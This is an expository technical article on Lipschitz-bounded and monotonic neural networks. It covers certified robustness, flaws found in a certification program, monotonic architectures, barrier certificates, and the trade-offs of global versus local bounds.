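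An earlier method, Lipschitz-margin training, adds √2 · Lε to the score of every wrong class. Leino and colleagues object that this penalises the network even for classes that score far below the correct one, so their extra class depends only on the closest rival. More recent losses reduce unnecessary penalties further. The one used in BRONet, for example, puts less weight on images whose margin is already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the others.

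### What can a 1-Lipschitz network compute?

The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But the two weight vectors are (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with norm √2, so the product of their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. If both are scaled to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2 instead.

No other choice of weights does better with one hidden layer. Let the network be Σ vᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ), where the vectors v and w each have length at most 1. For large positive x, only units with positive wᵢ affect the slope, and for large negative x, only those with negative wᵢ do. The absolute values of the two slopes therefore sum to at most Σ |vᵢwᵢ|, which is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For |x|, they must sum to 2. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, and the norm limit prevents the other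 layers from compensating with larger weights.

*GroupSort*, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in 2019, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group, so it keeps every value and changes only their order. With groups of two, it puts the larger value first. A network can then compute |x| exactly by mapping x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and taking the dot product with (1/√2, −1/√2). Both weight vectors have norm 1.

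The absolute values in *LipNeXt* can also sort pairs when combined with rotations. Rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45° gives (−1.41, 2.83). Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives (3, 1), the sorted pair. Since the neighbouring layers can learn such rotations, the two activations have the same expressive power when *LipNeXt* applies absolute values to half of the channels.

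According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that GroupSort networks with limited norms can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function as closely as desired. The proof requires that for any two of these networks, others can compute their pointwise maximum and minimum, which sorting makes possible. It also requires that for any two inputs, some network can produce any two chosen values that satisfy the Lipschitz bound. The result applies to weights limited in the maximum norm and does not transfer directly to the Euclidean norm that the certificates use.

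ReLU networks can recover the lost power with *residual* layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. One such layer, called CPL, computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ max(0, θx + b)

With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 max(0, x), which equals −|x|. The layer is 1-Lipschitz for any non-zero θ because its slope matrix is the identity minus a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, and therefore has eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on any closed and bounded domain.

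Both theorems concern a single output, and *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the general case of several outputs as unknown. Stacking single-output networks may not preserve the bound, because ten 1-Lipschitz functions can together form a vector function with a Lipschitz constant of √10, or about 3.2.

This gap matters less for classification than it might seem, because the simpler certificate needs only a bound on each score. If the ideal classifier divides the domain into one region per class, each class's score can be the distance to the edge of its region, positive inside and negative outside. Each score is then 1-Lipschitz. At a point whose distance to the nearest boundary is d, the correct class's score is d and every other score is at most −d, so the correct class leads by at least 2d. Dividing this lead by 2 certifies the full distance d. A separate network for each class could therefore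 come arbitrarily close to the best possible certificates. It is still unknown whether a single network with shared layers, the kind people use in practice, can do as well. None of these theorems guarantees that gradient descent will find the right weights.

### Why standard attention has no global bound

The layers so far all have a known Lipschitz constant, but the attention layer in transformers, the architecture of most language models, has none. Attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and it computes the weights from products of the items themselves. In the simplest case, the items are two numbers, t and c, and all the weight matrices are 1. The new value of the first item is

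(1 − p) · t + p · c, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(t² − tc))

At t = 0, p is ½ and changes at a rate of c/4, so the slope of the output with respect to t is ½ + c²/4. For c = 10 this is 25.5, and for c = 100 it is 2,500.5. The slope grows without limit as c increases, so no finite L works for all c. *Lipschitz Thinking* credits Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih with showing in 2021 that the general result holds in every norm of the usual family.

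The result requires unbounded inputs. If every item lies within a fixed range, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows quickly with the size of the range. Transformers also usually divide each item by the spread of its values. This step has no useful bound either, because dividing by a spread near zero greatly magnifies small changes in the input.

One Lipschitz version of attention computes the weights from squared distances instead of dot products, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every part of the transformer that makes the network hard to bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that these designs have mainly helped to stabilise training, and that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

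### When the program breaks the theorem

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of M by starting from some vector v, multiplying it repeatedly by MᵀM, and reporting ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate never exceeds it. The margin certificate divides by L, so low estimates make every certified radius too large.

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, then treats the result in the same way, and so on. After n steps it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and then takes n further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. Here are both methods for a matrix that multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and 1.8, with power iteration starting from (0.1, 1):

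| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.802 | 2.691 |
| 1 | 1.803 | 2.269 |
| 2 | 1.805 | 2.092 |
| 3 | 1.807 | 2.021 |
| 4 | 1.811 | 2.002 |

The true norm is 2. The power iteration estimate barely changes between steps, so a program that stops when the change is small could stop here, with a value 9% too low. If ten layers had the same error, the product of their estimates would be too small by a factor of about 2.7. Starting from the vector (0, 1), power iteration would return 1.8 at every step. A Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, but the result is a valid upper bound after any number of steps.

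Leino and colleagues knew that their estimates during training might be too low. They argued, correctly, that this does no harm if the final certificate uses a true upper bound, and they ran power iteration to convergence to get one. But power iteration converges from below, so its estimates may never reach a true upper bound.

This was a flaw in the design. Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the program itself:

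- A mistake in the step that rescales vectors during power iteration gave far too small a norm for layers with small weights.
- The program certified any input for which all the scores were equal, at every radius, although the lead there is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input, and the search succeeded on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.
- For extremely small weights, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero, which makes every certified radius infinite.

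To exploit the first flaw, they took an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45% and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This doesn't change the true product of norms, or the network's outputs, since a ReLU passes on a positive scale factor unchanged. But the program now reported that the network was correct and provably robust on 98.42% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. (*Lipschitz Thinking* reports an attack success rate above 98.42%, which doesn't match this count.) Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who checked it with this program would believe it was robust.

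Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny and proved that it certifies a vector of scores only if no input change within the radius can alter the label. The program computes with exact fractions, and when it shortens numbers to save time, it adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

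Using the safe bounds barely reduces the number of images certified. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, trained with the abstain class, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images are actually robust at that radius. Certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the Lipschitz bounds beforehand took about 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network and hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

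Orthogonal layers need no norm estimates, provided the stored weights are orthogonal. *LipNeXt* trains in bfloat16, which has only two to three significant decimal digits, so rounding could disturb orthogonality far more than the shortened exponential does. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that the bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. One remedy would be to compute a safe upper bound on the norm of each stored matrix after training, for example by Gram iteration, and use the product of these bounds instead of assuming L = 1.

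## How are networks built to be monotonic everywhere?

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change, but not whether it rises or falls. A network with L = 1 can still predict a lower price for a house when its floor area grows. The earliest monotonic designs prevent this for every pair of inputs by restricting the signs of the weights, and some later ones do so by controlling the slope directly.

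### Non-negative weights

Take a network in which no weight is negative and no activation function ever decreases. Suppose x′ is at least as large as x in every coordinate. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and going from x to x′ changes that sum by

Σ wⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)

Neither factor is ever negative, so no sum decreases. The constants cancel, so they can have any sign. The activation function preserves the order, so the second layer receives a vector that is at least as large in every coordinate. The same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) presents this argument as an induction for networks with one input.

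A parameterisation, like those for orthogonal weights, keeps every weight non-negative by computing it as v², |v| or eᵛ from an unrestricted number v.

With ReLU activations, however, such a network is also *convex*, which for a single input means that its slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the larger of a convex function and zero. Every layer's outputs are therefore convex functions of the input, and the network can't fit a curve that rises and then levels off. Suppose a field yields 0, 1 and 1 tonnes of grain with 0, 1 and 2 bags of fertiliser. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2, so a network that fits those two points exactly predicts at most 0.5 tonnes at 1. However large the network is, it misses at least one of the three points by 0.25 tonnes or more.

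For years the usual remedy was a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is flat at both ends. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes two drawbacks. The network's output is bounded too, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the data, and training is fragile because positive terms add up instead of cancelling. For example, with 100 inputs of 0.5 and weights of 0.2, a unit receives z = 10, where the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.00005 and almost no gradient gets through.

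Depth also matters. Suppose a lender scores income and deposit from 0 to 10 and approves a loan only if both are at least 3. The output should be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 10) and (10, 2), and 1 at (3, 3). No network with one hidden layer and non-negative weights can do this, whatever increasing activation it uses. For a unit with weights w₁ and w₂, the weighted sum is 3(w₁ + w₂) at (3, 3) and averages 6(w₁ + w₂) over (2, 10) and (10, 2). At least one of those two points therefore activates the unit at least as strongly as (3, 3) does. The output is the sum of the units' contributions, so it can't be higher at (3, 3) than at (0, 0) without also being higher at (2, 10) or (10, 2). *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) mentions another such function of two inputs from the earlier literature.

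### Units that bend the other way

An early fix is the *min-max network*, which Joseph Sill proposed in 1997. It computes several groups of increasing linear functions, takes the largest value in each group, and returns the smallest of these. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) explains that the maximum produces the convex parts of the curve and the minimum produces the concave parts. For example, min(x, 1) is enough to fit the fertiliser data. Such a network can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes, but it is slow to train because only the linear function that sets the output receives a gradient for each example.

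In 2023, Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the ordinary layered form but mixed the activations within each layer. Some units use the ReLU, some use its *point reflection*, −max(0, −z) = min(0, z), and the rest use a bounded, S-shaped function. The reflected ReLU is increasing but concave, so a single unit fits the fertiliser data exactly, as 1 + min(0, x − 1). The designer has to divide each layer's units among the three types before training. Runje and Shankaranarayana proved that such networks can approximate any monotonic function, but their proof used only the bounded units and required more layers as the number of inputs grew.

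Sartor and colleagues showed that the bounded units are unnecessary and that four layers of weights are enough for any number of inputs. An activation *saturates* on one side if it approaches a fixed value there. The ReLU saturates on the left and its reflection on the right. They proved that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers, whose activations saturate on alternating sides, can approximate any monotonic function as closely as desired at any finite set of points.

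For the lender's rule, the proof starts by listing the points in order of output: A = (2, 10) with output 0, B = (10, 2) with output 0, and C = (3, 3) with output 1.

1. For each pair of points, a unit in the first layer separates the earlier point from the later one by a straight boundary, and is close to zero on the earlier point's side. The boundary can be "income above 6" for A and B, "income above 2.5" for A and C, and "deposit above 2.5" for B and C.
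2. For each point, a unit in the second layer marks a region that contains the point but no later point. For A, this is the region with income below 2.5, and for B the region with deposit below 2.5.
3. For each point, a unit in the third layer responds only outside the regions of all earlier points. The unit for C responds if income and deposit are both above 2.5.
4. The output adds up the third-layer units, each weighted by the increase in output from the previous point on the list. Here the last unit has weight 1 and the others 0.

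The list runs in order of output, so none of these final weights is negative. The activations have to alternate because a unit that responds only where several conditions hold must be flat wherever any of them fails, and the sign of its input there changes from one layer to the next. (The paper breaks ties in the list arbitrarily, but the argument needs the smaller input to come first, since no increasing unit can separate the two in the other order.)

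A monotonic network that matches a monotonic function f at finitely many points also has limited error between them. If x lies in a box whose lowest corner p and highest corner q are among those points, the network and f both take values at x between f(p) and f(q). The error inside the box is therefore at most f(q) − f(p), which a fine enough grid makes as small as desired. The construction is impractical, though, because it uses a first-layer unit for every pair of points, or almost half a million units for 1,000 points.

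Two layers of non-positive weights with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers of non-negative weights with a reflected ReLU. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), in which both weights are −1, equals min(1, x). The theorem therefore implies that a four-layer ReLU network can approximate any monotonic function if all its weights are non-positive, whereas non-negative weights limit it to convex monotonic functions.

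Such a network is hard to start training. If the inputs are positive and the constants are zero, every unit in the first layer outputs zero and passes on no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore drop the sign restriction and let each weight choose its activation. They split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and compute

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where σ is the ReLU or another increasing activation that saturates. The first term increases with x. In the second, σ(−x) decreases but its weights are negative, so the term increases too. With the ReLU, a weight of 2 gives 2 max(0, x), and a weight of −2 gives 2 min(0, x). The size of a weight sets the slope and its sign sets which side is flat, so training can choose both. This adds a second matrix multiplication per layer, which caused no noticeable slowdown in their tests.

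### Leaving the other inputs free

Most monotonicity rules concern only some of the inputs. For example, the price of a house should rise with floor area but may depend on location in any way. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* credits Lang with showing in 2005 that it is enough to restrict the first-layer weights of the chosen inputs, as long as all later weights are positive. When the other inputs stay fixed, they only add a constant to each first-layer sum, so the original proof still works.

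This leaves the network free to learn any dependence on the other inputs. Suppose the network receives the chosen input x together with both z and −z for a free input z, and is increasing in all three. Any change in z lowers either z or −z, so monotonicity only constrains how outputs compare when z is the same. In that case, a larger x must give at least as large an output, which is the required rule. The theorem of Sartor and colleagues therefore also covers functions that are monotonic in x alone.

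For an input that should lower the output, the first-layer weights are negative instead. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses the layers of Runje and Shankaranarayana to model a fluid's internal energy, which rises with entropy and falls with volume. It marks the two inputs with +1 and −1, and all later layers have non-negative weights. (The paper names softmax as its activation, which would break the guarantee because raising one of its inputs lowers the other outputs. It may mean softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.)

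### Integrating a positive slope

A differentiable function of one variable is increasing if its slope is positive, so a network can learn the slope and integrate it. This is the idea of Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. Their function is

F(x; z) = β(z) + ∫₀ˣ g(t; z) dt

The weights of the network g can have any sign, but its final activation keeps its output positive. This output, g(x; z), is the slope of F in x, so F increases in x wherever g is evaluated. The free inputs z can affect both g and the starting value β in any way.

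This works for only one chosen input at a time. If a second chosen input were part of z, F could fall as that input rises. Summing separate integrals, one for each chosen input, restores the guarantee, but such a sum can't represent the lender's rule, because it too would have to rise at (3, 3) without rising at (2, 10) or (10, 2).

The guarantee also assumes an exact integral, whereas a program evaluates g at finitely many points. For example, the exact integral of g(t) = e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which always increases. A one-point approximation multiplies x by g(x/2), which gives x·e^(−x/2), and this decreases once x is above 2. With dozens of evaluation points the error is usually tiny, but a g that changes sharply between them could still break monotonicity.

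### Adding a linear term to a Lipschitz-bounded network

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start from a network g with a global Lipschitz bound λ in the *1-norm*, which measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates. Let I be the set of inputs in which the output should increase. The final function is

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summed over i in I

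When one input in I increases by h and the others stay fixed, the input vector moves a distance h, so g falls by at most λh. The linear term rises by exactly λh, so the sum f can't fall, whatever the weights of g. The function f can still rise or fall as inputs outside I increase. For each input xᵢ in I, ∂g/∂xᵢ lies between −λ and λ, so ∂f/∂xᵢ lies between 0 and 2λ.

The guarantee holds with a Euclidean bound as well as a 1-norm bound, since changing one coordinate by h is a move of length h in either norm, although Kitouni and colleagues state that the construction works only with the 1-norm. The 1-norm bound does allow a wider range of functions. For f to be flat in two chosen inputs at once, g needs a slope of −λ in both. The 1-norm bound allows this because it limits each slope separately, but a Euclidean bound doesn't, because that slope vector has length √2·λ. To impose the 1-norm bound,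 Kitouni and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute weights in each column of each matrix, and they use GroupSort activations so that the network can still reach the steepest slopes the bound allows.

The designer has to choose λ, and if it is too small, f cannot fit steep parts of the target. In return, f is guaranteed to be monotonic everywhere, and its output can change by at most 2λ times the distance between any two inputs.

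Kitouni and colleagues tested the method on noisy samples of log(x) with part of the range missing, either in the middle or at the upper end. For each of four sets of noise, they trained ten unconstrained networks and ten monotonic networks with λ = 1. The unconstrained networks fit the noise, and where data were missing they often bent in directions that depended on the last few points or on the random starting weights. The monotonic networks always increased, even when the last noisy points sloped downward.

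The results are plots without error figures. They differ because a monotonic function must stay between its values at the two edges of a gap, but has no fixed upper limit beyond the last data point. There it can't fall, and it can climb by at most 2 per unit of x, which still allows a wide range of curves.

The LHCb experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has used this design to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. An unconstrained network learned to reject particles that travelled unusually far before decaying, because most such particles in the simulated training data were background. But physicists particularly want the rare long-lived particles, including kinds nobody has yet seen. Making the score increase with distance and momentum keeps these particles, even at values beyond the training data. LHCb adopted the monotonic network as its main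 selection algorithm for the Large Hadron Collider's third run.

### Training freely and proving monotonicity afterwards

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) leaves the weights unrestricted and proves monotonicity after training. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to each input variable is a sum over the active units, as noted earlier. A mixed-integer programme finds the minimum of this sum over the whole domain. It uses a 0-or-1 variable for each unit to mark whether the unit is active, and requires these variables to match the activations at some point in the domain. If the minimum is at least zero, the network is monotonic in that input variable.

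The function 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) never decreases, but it has a negative weight, so the signs of its weights alone can't prove this. On its own, the second unit would give a slope of −1. However, every x that activates it also activates the first unit, so the slope is always 0, 2 or 1. The programme finds this because both variables depend on the same x. Liu and colleagues' trained networks used many such combinations. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic input to the output had a negative product of weights.

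Training uses the penalty on negative slopes at random points, described earlier. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. Aiming for slopes of at least zero always left the minimum slightly negative, so they added a small safety margin. (Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)² with b positive, would instead tolerate slopes down to −b. Something like max(0, b − slope)² would have the intended effect.)

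Liu and colleagues proved a network with 100 hidden units monotonic in less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer, but they consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 variables. For deeper networks, they prove each pair of layers monotonic separately. The whole network is monotonic if every pair is, but it can still be monotonic when some pairs are not, so they also train each pair to be monotonic.

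One of their examples shows why plots can't replace the proof. They trained a network on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The predicted risk should rise with each of four counts of earlier offences. For one person, varying each count alone gave four rising curves, but lowering several counts together raised the predicted risk. The curves didn't show this because each varied only one count.

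### Correcting each prediction

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, accept that the network may break the rule and correct its answers. Their tool, COMET, replaces f(x) with

max f(x′), over all x′ that are no larger than x in the chosen inputs and equal to x in the rest

This *upper envelope* is monotonic for any f, because raising a chosen input only adds candidates to the maximum. For the earlier function x + 0.3 sin(2πx), which dips between data points, the envelope would stay at 0.59 from about x = 0.34 until the function returned to that value at 0.84. A lower envelope takes the minimum over larger inputs, and COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

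When several inputs are chosen, the search must vary them together. Suppose f is 5 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Searching along one input at a time would correct (1, 0) to 5 but leave (1, 1) at 0, which creates a new violation. A joint search finds (0, 0) from both points and corrects both to 5.

The correction requires a solver call for every prediction. On Auto MPG, a small dataset of cars and their fuel consumption, each call took a few seconds. Finding the worst violating pair for a single input took 48.29 minutes, because the solver had to search for both points in the pair. A few seconds may be fine for a mortgage decision but is too slow for LHCb, and the time grows with the size of the network.

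The corrections were often needed because the best ordinary networks had monotonicity violations involving up to half of the Auto MPG points, and up to 98% of the points in other cases. Retraining on violations from the solver removed 62% of them on average, so the guarantee still depended on the envelope.

### Accuracy on shared datasets

Sartor and colleagues compared methods on five datasets with between 2 and 8 monotonic inputs. These are eight of their nine results, which also include deep lattice networks, built from interpolated look-up tables, and boosted decision trees (XGBoost). For the two error columns, lower is better:

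| Method | COMPAS, accuracy (%) | Blog posts, error | Loans, accuracy (%) | Auto MPG, squared error | Heart disease, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 | 0.176 | 63.7 | – | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 0.163 | 64.9 | 10.14 | 75 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 0.161 | 65.1 | 13.34 | 86 |
| Free training, then proof | 68.8 | 0.159 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 0.154 | 65.2 | 10.31 | 89 |
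| Mixed activations | 69.2 | 0.154 | 65.3 | 8.37 | 89 |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | 69.3 | 0.160 | 65.4 | 7.58 | 90 |
| Sign-switched activations | 69.5 | 0.149 | 65.4 | 7.34 | 94 |

The newest method is best or tied for best in every column, but usually by a small margin. The COMPAS test set in Liu and colleagues' experiments had 1,235 people, so an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the highest and lowest accuracies in that column differ by only 1.7 points. The figures in the first three rows match those in the two 2020 papers, so Sartor and colleagues probably copied them instead of running those methods again. The table omits COMET, whose paper reports a squared error of 8.81 on Auto MPG and an accuracy of 86% on heart disease.

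The results in the sigmoid row are surprisingly strong, given that a network with non-negative weights reached only 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS and an error of 0.168 on the blog data in Liu and colleagues' comparison. They gave that network the same structure as their own ReLU networks, so it was probably convex, which may explain much of the difference.

*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains an unrestricted network so that its slope matches a learned, non-negative *slack*. This encourages monotonicity but does not guarantee it. In the paper's test, the method fitted the data more closely than the network of Sartor and colleagues. A check on a dense grid found no violations in any of ten training runs, though this does not prove that the networks are monotonic between the grid points.

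### Proving safety from the corners of boxes

A monotonic network can also help prove other properties. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use one to show that a system never reaches an unsafe state. The network computes a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η. In its simplest form it must satisfy three conditions:

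1. B is at most γ at every starting state.
2. B is at least η at every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most δ now, it is at most δ after the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

The system starts with B at most δ and the third condition keeps it there, so the system never reaches a state where B is η or more.

Alavi and colleagues assume that the system's dynamics are monotonic, meaning that a larger state and a larger disturbance never lead to a smaller next state. They also assume that the unsafe set is *upper-closed*, meaning that any state larger than an unsafe state is also unsafe. Road traffic is a typical example, since more cars now mean at least as many cars later, and a road that is too full stays too full if more cars join.

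Under these assumptions, they cover the state space with boxes and check only the lowest corner l and the highest corner h of each box. For the first condition, they check B(h) in the boxes that cover the starting states. For the second, they check B(l) in the boxes that cover the unsafe states. For the third, they check that if B(l) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ one step after h under the largest disturbance.

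To see why this check is enough, take any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ. Since l ≤ x and B is monotonic, B(l) ≤ δ, so the check applies. Since x ≤ h and the dynamics are monotonic, the state after x is no larger than the state after h, so B is also at most δ at the state after x.

Suppose a tank holds up to 5 metres of water, loses half of it every hour and then gains up to 1 metre of rain. It starts below 1 metre, and levels of 4 or more are unsafe. Let B(x) = x, γ = 2, δ = 2.5 and η = 3, with the boxes [0, 2], [2, 3] and [3, 5]. The first box covers all starting levels, and B is at most 2 there. The last box covers all unsafe levels, and B is at least 3 there. After an hour with maximum rain, the highest levels in the first two boxes, 2 and 3 metres, become 2 and 2.5 metres, so both boxes pass the third check. The third box doesn't need this check because B is above 2.5 throughout it.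 These calculations prove that the level never exceeds 2.5 metres, for every starting level and every pattern of rain.

Requiring B to be monotonic does not rule out any safe system. If the system is safe, B can be set low at every state that lies below some reachable state and high everywhere else. This B is monotonic, and it is never low at an unsafe state, because the reachable state above it would then be unsafe too. The corner checks can still fail for a safe system if the boxes are too coarse, and the method then has to refine the boxes.

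The certificate must be monotonic by construction, since a single dip inside a box would invalidate the argument. Alavi and colleagues use a variant of the min-max network that includes the largest coordinate of the state as a feature. They train it on the violations at the corners of the boxes. A loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate is valid, though training may never reach it. The method needs only a simulator that returns the next state, not equations for the system.

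Their largest example, a network of oscillators based on a power-grid test case, has 13,659 state variables. Training produced a controller and its certificate in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator queries. For a traffic model with 1,000 road sections, training took 9 minutes and 151,001 queries. Shi and colleagues' verifier needed billions of boxes for eight state variables, although their systems were not monotonic and they proved a different property.

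The number of queries in all the main benchmarks is n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables and K is the number of steps ahead the certificate covers. For traffic, K was 50,000. A larger K reduces the need for small boxes, whose number otherwise grows quickly. With K = 1, a traffic model with only two sections needed 103,000 boxes.

These benchmarks also suit the method unusually well. In each, every variable is below one limit in the starting states, and at least one variable is above a higher limit in the unsafe states. The largest variable, a built-in feature of the network, is therefore enough to separate the two sets. This may be why a plain non-negative network and a classical min-max network of similar size both failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours. An unsafe set defined by a weighted sum of the variables, for instance, would be a harder test.

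The assumption that the dynamics are monotonic has to come from knowledge of the system, because no finite number of simulator queries can establish it. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotonic one. The usual embedding doubles the number of variables, and the larger system may have unsafe behaviour that the original doesn't, so the proof can fail even when the original is safe.

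## What does a global guarantee cost in accuracy?

Guaranteeing monotonicity reduced accuracy little or not at all on the shared datasets, but global Lipschitz bounds have often reduced it substantially. In the experiments of Leino and colleagues, a standard network classified 85.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 77.0% for a network of the same size trained with a global bound. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on MNIST at the larger of their two radii, and by only 0.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

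Some of this loss in accuracy may come from requiring any robustness, which would also reduce the accuracy of a network that is robust only around the data. The rest would come from limiting the slope where there are no data, or from using a bound that is larger than the true slope.

### The case for local bounds

A local bound only has to cover the steepest slope in the ball around one image. In Leino and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network, the product of the layers' norms was about 10⁷, while searches in the balls around test images found an average local Lipschitz constant of 96.2. Certifying a Euclidean radius of 36/255 with a constant of 10⁷ would require the top class to lead by about two million, while a constant of 96.2 would require a lead of about 19.

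According to Leino and colleagues, Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that global bounds on ordinary networks are too large to certify any useful radius. They also cite Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues as showing in 2020 that a classifier for well-separated classes needs to be smooth only near the data. The inputs between a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry are mostly meaningless blends, so a score that changes steeply there does no harm. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), which proposes a global method, lists its reliance on global constants as a limitation because they can be conservative.

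*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) defends global bounds in principle, although Leino and colleagues also cite it among the doubters. The paper proves that if points with opposite labels are always more than c apart, some function with a global Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and is robust at every radius below c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a global bound could certify 95% of them at a radius of about 2.29, which is 16 times the usual 36/255.

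Huster and colleagues object to using the product of layer norms to bound the Lipschitz constant. A zigzag function of one variable whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They proved a limit on how much the slope of a ReLU network can vary for a given product of norms, measured in the maximum norm. For a zigzag with m bends, this limit implies a product of at least m + 1, however deep the network is. With ten bends, every certificate computed from the product is therefore at least 11 times too small. Sorting activations such as GroupSort remove this particular obstacle.

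### Turning local certificates into a global one

Suppose the input is a single number, with a negative label at 0 and a positive label at 1. Let f equal −1 up to 0.45, rise with slope 20 to reach 1 at 0.55, and remain at 1 after that. f is flat within 0.4 of either point, so a local bound certifies both points at a radius of 0.4. The global Lipschitz constant is 20, which certifies a radius of only 1/20 = 0.05.

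This seems to favour local bounds, but a different function does better:

g(x) = (x − 0.5) / 0.4

Its slope is 2.5 everywhere and its values at the two points are −1.25 and 1.25, so its global constant certifies both points at a radius of 1.25/2.5 = 0.5. The global certificate for f was weak because f rises only in a narrow strip, which makes its slope there steep.

The third theorem of Leino and colleagues shows that such a replacement always exists. Let f be a classifier whose answer is the sign of a single score, and let S be any finite set of points that local Lipschitz bounds certify at radius ε. Then some function g gives the same answers on S, and its global Lipschitz constant certifies every point of S at radius ε. The proof builds g from distances:

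1. Points of S with different labels are more than 2ε apart, by the same midpoint argument as for the abstaining classifier.
2. Give every input the label of the nearest point in S. The boundary B between the two labels then consists of inputs whose two nearest points, with different labels, are equally far away.
3. Let d(x) be the distance from x to B, and let g(x) be d(x)/ε on the positive side and −d(x)/ε on the negative side.
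4. Moving x by a distance h changes its distance to B by at most h. If the move crosses B, the distances on the two sides add up to at most h. The Lipschitz constant of g is therefore at most 1/ε.
5. Any input on B is equally far from two points that are more than 2ε apart, so it is more than ε from both. Since these are the nearest points in S, it is more than ε from all the others too.

At every point p in S, |g(p)| is therefore greater than 1, while the score can change by at most ε · 1/ε = 1 within the ball. The sign cannot change, which proves the theorem. (At step 5, the printed proof uses a separation of ε instead of the 2ε that its own lemma provides. That would give only half the required distance.)

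### What the theorem leaves open

The function g classifies images like a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it may do badly on new ones. Huster and colleagues say the same of a similar function they built. The theorem also applies to a test set, but building g for a test set requires already knowing f's outputs on it. The theorem therefore shows that global bounds don't rule out good certificates, but it doesn't show whether training can find a function that has such certificates and also works on new data.

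The theorem gives a function rather than a network, but εg is 1-Lipschitz, so by the approximation result of Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, a 1-Lipschitz residual network can approximate it as closely as needed. The value of εg at each point of S exceeds ε by some margin, and a network that approximates εg to within the smallest of these margins also certifies all of S. The result gives no upper bound on the network's size.

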